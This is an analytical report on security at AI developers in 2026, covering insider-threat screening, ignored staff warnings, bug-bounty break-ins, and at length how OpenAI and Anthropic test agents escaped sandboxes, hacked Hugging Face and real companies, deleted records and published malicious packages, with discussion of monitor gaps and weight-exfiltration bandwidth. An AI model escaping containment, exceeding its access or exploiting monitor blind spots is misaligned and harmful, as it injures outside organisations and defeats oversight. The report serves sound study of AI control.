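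The counterargument is that much of what prosecutors cited against Alfozan is ordinary for an immigrant. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that he had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years, and that the family had one-way tickets to fly there three days after his arrest. His lawyers replied that his wife had to leave the country because her work authorisation had ended, that she had permission to return, and that he was about to start parental leave. Prosecutors also mentioned electronic devices in his home, which the lawyers said monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box.

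Some of the other evidence, such as the alleged recordings, is harder to explain innocently, but a screening team would see the family ties and travel long before any recordings. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 1,000 have close family abroad and visit them, and three of those 1,000 are planning a theft. A rule that flags foreign ties would catch all three along with 997 innocent people. The team would then have to investigate all 1,000, which is expensive, or keep a third of the staff off sensitive work on very little evidence. US law also generally bars employers from discriminating by national origin.

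In 2018, the US Justice Department started its China Initiative against economic espionage, which included a number of cases against academics. It ended the programme in 2022 after critics complained that it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent and discouraged them from working in the country. AI developers recruit many foreign-born researchers, so if they gained a similar reputation they could lose people they need, some of whom would go to work for rivals abroad.

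Screening by origin would also miss people. Li is accused of taking files before leaving for another American company, and Ana Montes spied for Cuba out of political conviction. A stricter check at hiring might not have stopped Ding either, since he had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload. Repeated checks would have had a better chance, particularly if they covered outside jobs and companies, which are equally relevant for employees of any origin.

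Monitoring everyone's behaviour avoids singling out foreigners, but it takes away more privacy. An assistant that searches company documents can record every question an employee asks it. In Alfozan's case, such records became evidence. They might also show that someone had been reading about parental leave, a colleague's complaint or the company's own safety failures. Anthropic's plan to have AI search its development records for suspicious behaviour raises the same problem.

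Employees who doubt how the company will use these records may stop raising concerns. Shortly before Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). The three denied this in an open letter and warned that abrupt dismissals were "chilling" the company's open culture, according to Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026), a repost. OpenAI said in a memo that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. No public evidence shows who is right or connects the three with the recording device.

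Lost trust is also a security problem, because an insider-threat programme relies on colleagues to report worrying behaviour, and people report less when they expect an overreaction or fear becoming suspects. This doesn't rule out monitoring, but it favours written rules on what the company records, who may read it and for what purpose, with someone outside the security team checking that the company follows them.

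Based on the three cases, it seems sensible to start by blocking uploads to personal accounts, locking the executive conference room and reviewing the logs of everyone who resigns. These measures would have addressed the failures in the table without considering where employees were born. More intrusive vetting is easier to defend for the small group who can access the model weights, provided they know about it before they take the job.

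## Staff warnings and later break-ins

Employees are often the first to notice a weakness, because they know which files they can open without a good reason and they use the tools that nobody has checked. Journalists have reported staff warnings about security at OpenAI and break-ins at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so readers can compare some of what staff feared with what later happened.

### What OpenAI's staff warned about

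In a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's security said employees had been raising concerns with top executives and the board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The employees thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some concluded from the response that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

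One complaint was about the "monorepo", a single repository where OpenAI kept most of its code. Anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Its density and complexity may once have put off some attackers, but an AI agent can now search through that much material.

Employees also worried that much of OpenAI's research documentation was on the messaging service Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub. Three people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Staff often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems.

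OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor critical details of its models, such as the weights. It has restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that OpenAI is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job".

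One of Reuters' sources confirmed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work, so that part of OpenAI's reply doesn't rest on its word alone. The assurance about model weights matters too, but staff were mainly worried about research secrets, which a thief can take without accessing the weights. Holding regular reviews now doesn't contradict the complaint that there were none before. OpenAI didn't date either change and Reuters didn't date the individual complaints, so outsiders can't work out how long the fixes took.

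Some later warnings are better documented because reporters saw the messages. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The two thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, no new security measures followed.

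That reply was in effect a deferral, with no new date or compensating control. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Frenkel and colleagues that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises "a need to move faster".

### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole details about the design of its technology. OODA Loop's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024) reproduces the opening of the New York Times report that revealed the theft. The newspaper's two sources said that the details came from staff discussions of OpenAI's latest work and that the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

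Executives told the staff about the theft at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not contact the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They saw no danger to national security, since they took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state. The public found out in July 2024.

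The first is a fair reason for not writing to customers, who had lost nothing. The second is weaker, because OpenAI was relying on its own judgement of who the hacker was, and the FBI has far better means of checking. A private individual can also sell stolen material to a government.

An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2024 that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). OpenAI did not say what the issue was. If it was the flaw that let the hacker in, fixing it would not have changed how much an intruder could read once inside.

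OpenAI later told Reuters that the hacker had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company. Reuters' sources say the hacker took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. If both accounts are right, the company was discussing such details in channels that a thief could read with any one employee's account, which partly supports the employees' complaint.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote a memo in 2023 called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He argued that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He shared the memo with some board members after the intrusion, so it was partly a response to a known theft.

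OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner, who said on a podcast that this happened after he had raised his security concerns with the board. OpenAI denied that the two were connected and told the New York Times that it disagreed with his description of its security, as Jackson reports.

### Hacktron reaches OpenAI's shared repository

Three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in July 2026 under OpenAI's bug bounty programme. They began on 23 July by examining its public community forum, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI hack*. By 25 July they were in OpenAI's monorepo. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that they got from the first flaw to the repository in less than 72 hours.

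They relied on three weaknesses:

- the forum ran on another company's software, which included an outdated component
- OpenAI's login system did not separate the forum well enough from employees' accounts
- at least one employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code

The third involved standing access to code rather than a software flaw. Engineers connect coding agents to a repository so the agents can read and work on the code, but anyone who takes over an engineer's account gets the same access. Plumb notes that a monorepo does not isolate projects from each other as separate repositories do, and that agents make this more serious because their access can be broad and persistent. RAND and others advise companies to reduce this kind of access.

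The researchers proved their access by submitting one harmless change for review, and then stopped. They say they did not read or download any source code, but they describe what they could have reached as "huge", since employees connect their accounts to GitHub, Slack and email. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI acknowledged only "limited reads" of private-repository metadata, which is information about the code rather than the code itself. The company said it had fixed the flaws and cancelled the affected logins.

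The two accounts are compatible, because one describes what the researchers did and the other describes what they might have done. Neither shows whether the separate, restricted repositories that OpenAI mentioned to Reuters would have kept a thief out, because the researchers never tried to get into them.

Someone else normally has to approve a change before it becomes part of the shared code, so an intruder with one account may be unable to plant malicious code. Requiring approval doesn't protect secrets, because an intruder can steal them just by reading them.

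OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of Hacktron's report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. That is very fast, but it is unknown how long the flaws had existed before the report. The 14-hour figure also does not cover the older problem of how much an ordinary employee's account can access.

OpenAI responded to the report quickly, but its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote to the researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, according to messages seen by Frenkel and colleagues. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed a user's ChatGPT conversations on a compromised device. He said the report languished in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded, OpenAI fixed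 the flaw, and his group received $500.

Pusateri said OpenAI had taken immediate action on flaws that independent researchers reported. The company's 14-hour response to Hacktron supports his claim, but Wardle's experience doesn't. If a reporting channel works properly only for people with friends inside the company, the company will miss some warnings. Researchers who expect to be scolded and paid $500 may not report what they find.

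### Cathedral reaches Anthropic's Slack

In early October 2026, the start-up Cathedral Systems told Anthropic that it had broken into some of the company's internal systems through a weakness in sales and administration software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral's researchers had first tried for several days to get in through Anthropic's own software and failed. Their AI agents then found a way in through the suppliers' products in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

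Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which it said held contact details for some customers and partners and basic user account records. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Anthropic said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights, customers' messages or the model's answers.

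Anthropic's list covers the most valuable files and customer data. The Slack messages are harder to assess because none of these reports includes enough of them. A message about an unreleased model might contain only the launch date, or it might explain the training method that makes the model better than a rival's.

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had closed the gaps. It found no sign that anyone else had used the gaps. UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours* adds that Anthropic informed federal officials, which OpenAI had chosen not to do in 2023.

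This was a good response by the standards of the other cases. Many companies would have avoided the inconvenience of taking a service offline and kept using it while they waited for a patch. But the suppliers were confirming their own repairs. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, quoted by TechRadar, said the real measure was independent verification that the routes were closed.

The break-in came after Anthropic's hardening campaign, in which most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer. The researchers could not get in through Anthropic's own software, so the break-in is not evidence that the campaign failed, but the company was also exposed through products it did not write. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told TechRadar that a company's security is capped by its weakest supplier, whatever its own engineers do. That is slightly overstated, because a company can limit what each supplier's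 product can reach. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to Inc. Russia.

The two companies also disagree about how serious the incident was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so a dramatic finding is good for its business. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to play the incident down.

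Within days of the publicity, Cathedral became a partner in the next security sprint at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, according to the OpenAI announcement in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. No report suggests that OpenAI had any part in the break-in at Anthropic. But Cathedral now has a commercial relationship with one of the two developers, which may affect how it compares them.

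### Which warnings match a later incident

A staff warning closely matches a break-in only if it came first, concerned the same company and described a weakness that the intruders used. Few of the pairs meet all three conditions.

| Warning | Later incident | Interval | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff: the monorepo shows each user too much | Hacktron reaches it, July 2026 | More than three and a half years, if staff said this before ChatGPT | Close |
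| OpenAI staff: too much research is on Slack and GitHub | Hacker reads OpenAI's Slack, early 2023 | Unknown | Same weakness, but the order is unclear |
| The 2023 intrusion itself | Hacktron could have opened OpenAI's Slack, July 2026 | Over three years | Partial |
| Aschenbrenner, 2023: China could steal OpenAI's secrets | None publicly known at OpenAI | None | None so far |
| Two OpenAI employees: monitoring of model tests is too weak | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Months | Close |
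| OpenAI staff: internal information is too widely available | Alfozan's alleged searches, 2026 | Unknown | Loose |
| OpenAI staff: too much research is on Slack | Cathedral reads Anthropic's Slack, October 2026 | Unknown | Loose, because it was another company |

The first match is close because staff had complained about how far one person's access extended, and Hacktron used one person's access to reach the repository. Staff did not foresee the weak point in the forum, but their warning that any break-in would expose too much did not depend on it. The researchers did not read the code, so the incident doesn't show how much damage the open repository would have allowed.

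In the third row, the 2023 intrusion counts as a warning because every executive learned from it that a stranger could read the company's technical discussions. The warning can be reliably dated to OpenAI's staff meeting in April 2023, three years and three months before Hacktron broke in. Mohan Pedhapati, a Hacktron researcher, has since said that the break-in could have given him full access to Slack. The break-in only partly matches the warning because he did not use that access and OpenAI may by then have moved its most sensitive discussions elsewhere.

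Alfozan's case is less relevant here than the reaction to it suggests. Several former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised when OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room, but a hidden recorder has nothing to do with a shared code repository. His alleged searches through an internal AI tool are more closely related, because the tool can show an employee only what the company lets it read.

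Aschenbrenner's warning is the hardest to judge. No public evidence shows that China has stolen secrets from OpenAI, but a successful intelligence service would leave little trace. The 2023 breach supports his more modest claim that a state could break in. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, and if someone without government backing could get that far, a state probably could too.

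### Why hindsight flatters warnings

Reporters usually look for warnings after something has gone wrong, and they publish the ones that match what happened. Suppose employees raise 200 security concerns over four years, and ten of them are about weaknesses that later play a part in an incident. The public will hear about the ten, but managers had to choose among all 200, and some of the other 190 may have seemed more urgent at the time. These figures are invented, and no company has published real ones.

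Vague warnings are the easiest to match to a later break-in. "Our security is too lax" fits a stolen laptop, a bribed engineer and a runaway AI agent equally well. After a break-in, people also remember warnings as more specific than they were, which is a reason to give more weight to the emails that Frenkel and colleagues describe than to recollections of what somebody told an executive in 2022.

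News coverage can even turn an unrelated remark into a security warning. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that nobody should start such a gamble from a private company's Slack. He was objecting to a private company making that decision for everyone. After the Cathedral break-in, RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин* presented the remark as a concern about using ordinary messaging services to discuss critical work, so a reader would think Coxon had foreseen the break-in a month earlier.

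The published cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because when a company acts on a warning in time, there is no incident and nobody writes about it. OpenAI's restricted repositories may exist because somebody complained and a manager listened. The published cases therefore can't show what share of warnings the company ignored.

It is harder to argue that the danger of wide access was clear only in hindsight. Managers can know that an account with access to everything makes every flaw worse, even if they can't tell which of 200 flaws an attacker will find. They could have seen the benefit of showing engineers only the projects they work on without having predicted Hacktron. RAND's 2024 advice to let fewer people reach the weights follows the same logic.

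### Speed against security

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, attributes the companies' behaviour to competition. According to Reuters, he wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to keep out their country's most dangerous adversaries. When the executives replied to the two employees, they defended the pace of testing by pointing to the release date, which fits his explanation.

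Choosing speed over strict security can be rational for a company. Suppose strict security slows research by 5 percent, or about 18 days a year, and a theft would shorten the company's lead by half a year. Strict security then helps the company keep its lead only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 10 percentage points. An executive who puts that chance at 3 percent will choose speed, while a security engineer who puts it at 30 percent will want the controls.

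The executive's estimate is probably too low, because managers see every delay but may never find out about a theft. The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else, which a company has less reason to count. If a stolen model helps someone attack a hospital, for example, the developer bears only part of the harm.

The main reply is that openness inside the company helps make it productive. AI research grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their work freely, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. A researcher who can read a colleague's code may avoid repeating a failed experiment or find a better way to run her own. Coding agents are also more useful when they can work across projects, which the monorepo lets them do.

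Defenders can also point out that the companies have put more resources into security. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026 and later more than quadrupled its rewards for reports of critical flaws. In September it paused training of its most advanced models, and it then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. These two decisions show that the company could give up speed.

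That disproves the strongest version of DePue's claim, but not a weaker one. All of these steps came after the attack on Hugging Face, which drew in state and federal officials and the White House. The 2023 intrusion, which OpenAI kept from the public, led to a fix but no reported reorganisation. Outside attention seems to have given the company a stronger reason to avoid delay. Until then, a slower release hurt the company in ways that investors and rivals could see, while an open repository did not.

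A company can restrict some of its work without giving up internal openness altogether. OpenAI says it already keeps its most sensitive work in restricted repositories and shares much of the rest, which preserves a good deal of the open culture. Deciding what counts as sensitive is difficult because research teams may want to share a project to get help from colleagues, or restrict it to avoid scrutiny. Someone outside the team therefore has to make that decision, and review it when an obscure experiment becomes the company's next model.

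## AI agents that left their test environments

The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives in 2026 thought the company was not watching its newest models closely enough during tests. Tests of hacking ability are riskier than ordinary use because the developer has to let the model try to break into computers. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run these tests without the safeguards that would normally make the model refuse.

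In effect, the developer grants the model a waiver and relies on two compensating controls: a sandbox meant to keep the model's agents away from other systems, and monitoring meant to alert someone if they get out. In 2026 both controls had flaws, and models from both companies broke into the systems of organisations that had never agreed to take part.

### What OpenAI's tests lacked

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a piece of software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the other was a research model that it had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. Unlike the versions customers get, these models ran without filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, or automatic review of risky actions, according to OpenAI's technical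 report of 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's chain-of-thought monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not run on these tests either.

OpenAI had a cybersecurity tool that checked the research network for suspicious traffic and account activity. It could detect unusual behavior on a machine, but no program routinely monitored what the agents wrote to themselves or to each other.

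The purpose of the tests explains why OpenAI turned off the filters, but not why it left out the monitors. A monitor that only reads and reports doesn't stop a model from solving its task, so the tests would have measured the same ability with monitors running. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the omission to the company's focus on frontier training runs and its own staff's use of models, which it considered riskier. Monitoring also requires substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored model uses.

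The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but it could reach an internal service for installing software, which many workloads shared and which could go online. OpenAI has since concluded that it needed several independent barriers, so that a flaw in one service could not by itself let an agent out.

### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What the company did |
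|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response did not learn how important this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were exchanging messages and probing the network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over the software service | It rebuilt the service, closed the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July |
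| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual account activity | It stopped the tests and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, within about a day of the restart. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because they had worked out that it might have the answers to their tasks. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 1,200 agents exchanging messages and 700 taking part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

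Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, after they had also attacked OpenAI's research network and set off an alert there.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board when the company rebuilt the software service in early July. Responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days before the rebuild. Their discovery gave the company the information it needed to keep the tests closed, but the people deciding whether to reopen them apparently didn't have it.

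Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI says in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it says they "should have".

### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Starting on 23 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its model, Claude, might have had internet access. On 30 July it reported three incidents:

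- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, then stopped when it realised they were real.

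The same outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration itself. It had no adequate process for checking that a sandbox was sealed, and the instructions did not state which systems were off limits. Anthropic monitored most tests only through an automated review of some transcripts afterwards.

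On 10 August, US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about the incidents, and he found the reply inadequate. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) wrote that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone undetected for roughly three months. He pointed out that Anthropic had started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and he saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have detected the incidents.

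He was probably right about the systems. The three incidents took place in six of the roughly 141,000 test runs that Anthropic searched. If Anthropic had been reviewing a random tenth of all runs (a hypothetical share), it would have had a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six. Random sampling works for finding common faults, such as a model often giving up too early, but it is a poor way to find a rare break-in. These runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a monitor operating during the test would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm.

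Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. The longest delay between an incident and its discovery was therefore about seven months. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

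These delays measure how long Anthropic took to notice a problem, not how long it took to act on a reported one. Once it began looking, it went public within a week. The comparison with OpenAI depends on whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing partner saw unusual network traffic before 23 July. Casar also asked about this, and he said Anthropic had not answered.

### Which gaps were already known

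The agents in OpenAI's tests used several software flaws that the software's developer had not known about, so OpenAI could not have patched them in advance. But OpenAI knew from late May that agents could get online from an environment meant to be closed, and from early July that they could take over the service they had used to get online.

In the first week of July, OpenAI closed the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and blocked some of the agents' other requests. The agents then found another flaw in the same service. OpenAI blocked the test environment's access to the service on 20 July and later removed it. The block came about 55 days after the team's first observation, but only a day after the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. Cutting off the service was quick, so the delay came from the time OpenAI took to decide that the problem was serious.

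At least one of the flaws was already public when agents exploited it. On 19 July, they took control of a machine through a weakness in its operating system. OpenAI doesn't say in its report how long a patch had been available.

Two employees had also complained about the missing monitors, so at least some staff knew of that gap. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's system for testing models had no monitoring by default. It also quotes an employee who told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might try. That is a fair point about individual flaws, and it gives a company all the more reason to add a second barrier and monitor what gets past the first.

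The outage in early July was an obvious problem with an obvious fix, and the responders took the service offline the same day. The on-call staff's advice on 27 June is harder to defend, because they had already traced the suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability.

Anthropic's open connection counts as a new gap because there is no public evidence that anyone had noticed it. Anthropic knew that it was reviewing only a sample of transcripts, but it may not have considered this a weakness. It has since found other misconfigurations in its sandboxes, which models had used without compromising anything outside. These had become known gaps by 31 August, when Anthropic was still working on them and gave no date for closing them.

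### New barriers and monitors

OpenAI now bars its high-risk workloads from accessing the live internet, directly or through another system. Those that need web material get it from a service that stores copies, and other research workloads can fetch live pages only case by case. Risky code must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one. The sandbox and the cluster of machines around it have independent network limits.

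The monitors now cover all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June most directly, because responders now need a reason to let a test continue. Some of the other repairs were unfinished when OpenAI published its report, including a tool for shutting down a category of tests at once.

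Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It has asked every partner that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep internet access off by default, check the sandbox before every evaluation, tell the model what is off limits and monitor the model as it works.

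They should also confirm that each task has a solution. This takes little effort, and OpenAI's figures suggest that it matters. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that can't solve its task honestly and rarely gives up is more likely to look for a way out of its test environment.

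Training may make models less inclined to leave their test environments, but they still need a sealed sandbox. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour on real systems.

### Replaying July

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on the records of the July incident. The system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to step in before the agents reached outside services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

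Replaying the July attack is worthwhile, since a monitor that still missed it would be useless. But passing the replay is weaker evidence than passing a fresh test. While investigating the incident, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved, so the monitor may have become better at detecting this attack without becoming much better at detecting others.

The replay also can't show how agents would respond to being caught, because it contains only what they did when nobody interfered. In a live incident, some might try another route after the first alert. The replay doesn't test how staff respond to alerts either. An alert went off on 27 June, two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, and staff decided to let the test continue.

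The replay result also leaves out false alarms. A hypothetical monitor that checks 10,000 harmless runs a day and wrongly flags 1 percent of them would produce 100 false alarms a day, and staff could easily miss a real warning among them. The danger is real, since Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives.

It is also unclear which escape OpenAI counted from. According to its technical report, the agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. An alert half an hour after they regained access would have given roughly three days' warning. OpenAI's figure of "more than 30 hours" is consistent with this but suggests that the company counted from a later escape. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that the replay was the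 company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check.

Replaying past incidents is a favourable test for a monitor, so a failure is more informative than a success. Anthropic ran its new monitors on its own incidents. The monitors that work during a task caught them reliably, but those that review transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors classified its actions as harmless on that basis. A monitor that relies heavily on a model's explanations can therefore miss an incident when those explanations are wrong.

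### The September escape

In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network setting, although its environment was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the alert that exposed the agents had come 11 days after they regained internet access.

This is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI had not built its monitor around this escape. It is also evidence that the new containment was still incomplete about two months after the Hugging Face incident. The 18 minutes run from the escape to the start of a human review. Neither Business Today nor The Tribune reports when the model lost its connection.

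A single detected escape can't show how many others the monitors missed. OpenAI partly addresses this through random sampling. In its system, simple detectors first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and more thorough reviewers examine whatever the detectors flag. Because OpenAI is still evaluating whether the detectors recognise unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, it also sends the reviewers a random 5 percent of the traffic that the detectors passed. If an escape involved 20 pieces of traffic, each sampled independently, and the detectors missed them all, the chance that a reviewer would see at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A quick escape with only one or two pieces would probably be missed.

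In a more demanding test, someone who did not build the monitors would design and stage new escapes without warning the staff on call. The company could then count the escapes it caught, the escapes it missed and the false alarms, and measure how long people took to stop each escape. Anthropic's rules for partners include a similar test of the sandbox before an evaluation. The partner should have the model try to break out under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

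### What this means for model weights

None of the companies' accounts describes agents copying model weights. Anthropic's incidents took place in a partner's test environment, and partners normally use the model through an interface that does not expose the weights. In the OpenAI incident, the agents were looking for answers to their tasks.

OpenAI's case is still worrying because of what the agents could reach. On 19 July they gained full administrator rights over a research cluster and read 956 entries in the system where OpenAI keeps passwords and other credentials for its cloud services. The technical report doesn't state whether any of these entries would have provided a way to reach the model weights. A human thief who took over the agents' environment could have deliberately searched for one that did.

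An egress limit would have made a large difference here. The agents had internet access for about 12 days before OpenAI cut it off. In that time, a thief limited to 100 kilobytes a second could have sent out about 104 gigabytes, roughly half of a 2-terabyte model shrunk to a tenth of its size. At 10 megabytes a second, the thief could have copied the full-size model five times. The largest single download OpenAI reported was 731 megabytes, far smaller than a full set of weights, so the incident doesn't show whether the route could have carried one.

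OpenAI's clean-up suggests that it also kept model weights in too many places, despite RAND's advice to keep all copies on a few monitored systems. By 23 July the company had locked down the weights of the research model and related models. On 29 July it found another, little-used version and shut that down too. It later moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. These models were experimental, but the one behind most of the attack was among OpenAI's most capable at hacking, so a thief might have wanted it more than a finished model with safeguards.

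Completely disconnecting the weights would prevent this kind of theft over the network, but nobody can test a model without running it somewhere. It is more practical to keep the weights on separate machines from those where agents run code, and to let only text pass between them. This works only if an agent that takes over its own machine gains no credentials for the others, a condition that OpenAI's research cluster did not meet in July.

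### Stopping work until the control exists

After July, both companies stopped the work until a protection was ready, which they had not done for most of the gaps described so far. A pause gives researchers a reason to want the fix finished, whereas under a waiver or a deferral, research continues and the security team has to argue for the fix.

OpenAI had already paused its staff's access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests did not cover. It added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes these steps, was published the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The company had therefore recognised the need to monitor persistent models in everyday use while it was running hacking tests without the same protection.

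The pauses after the incident were much larger. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using online tools in its research clusters, then reviewed each workload. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Many other workloads stayed paused until engineers moved them to the new environments, starting with safety research.

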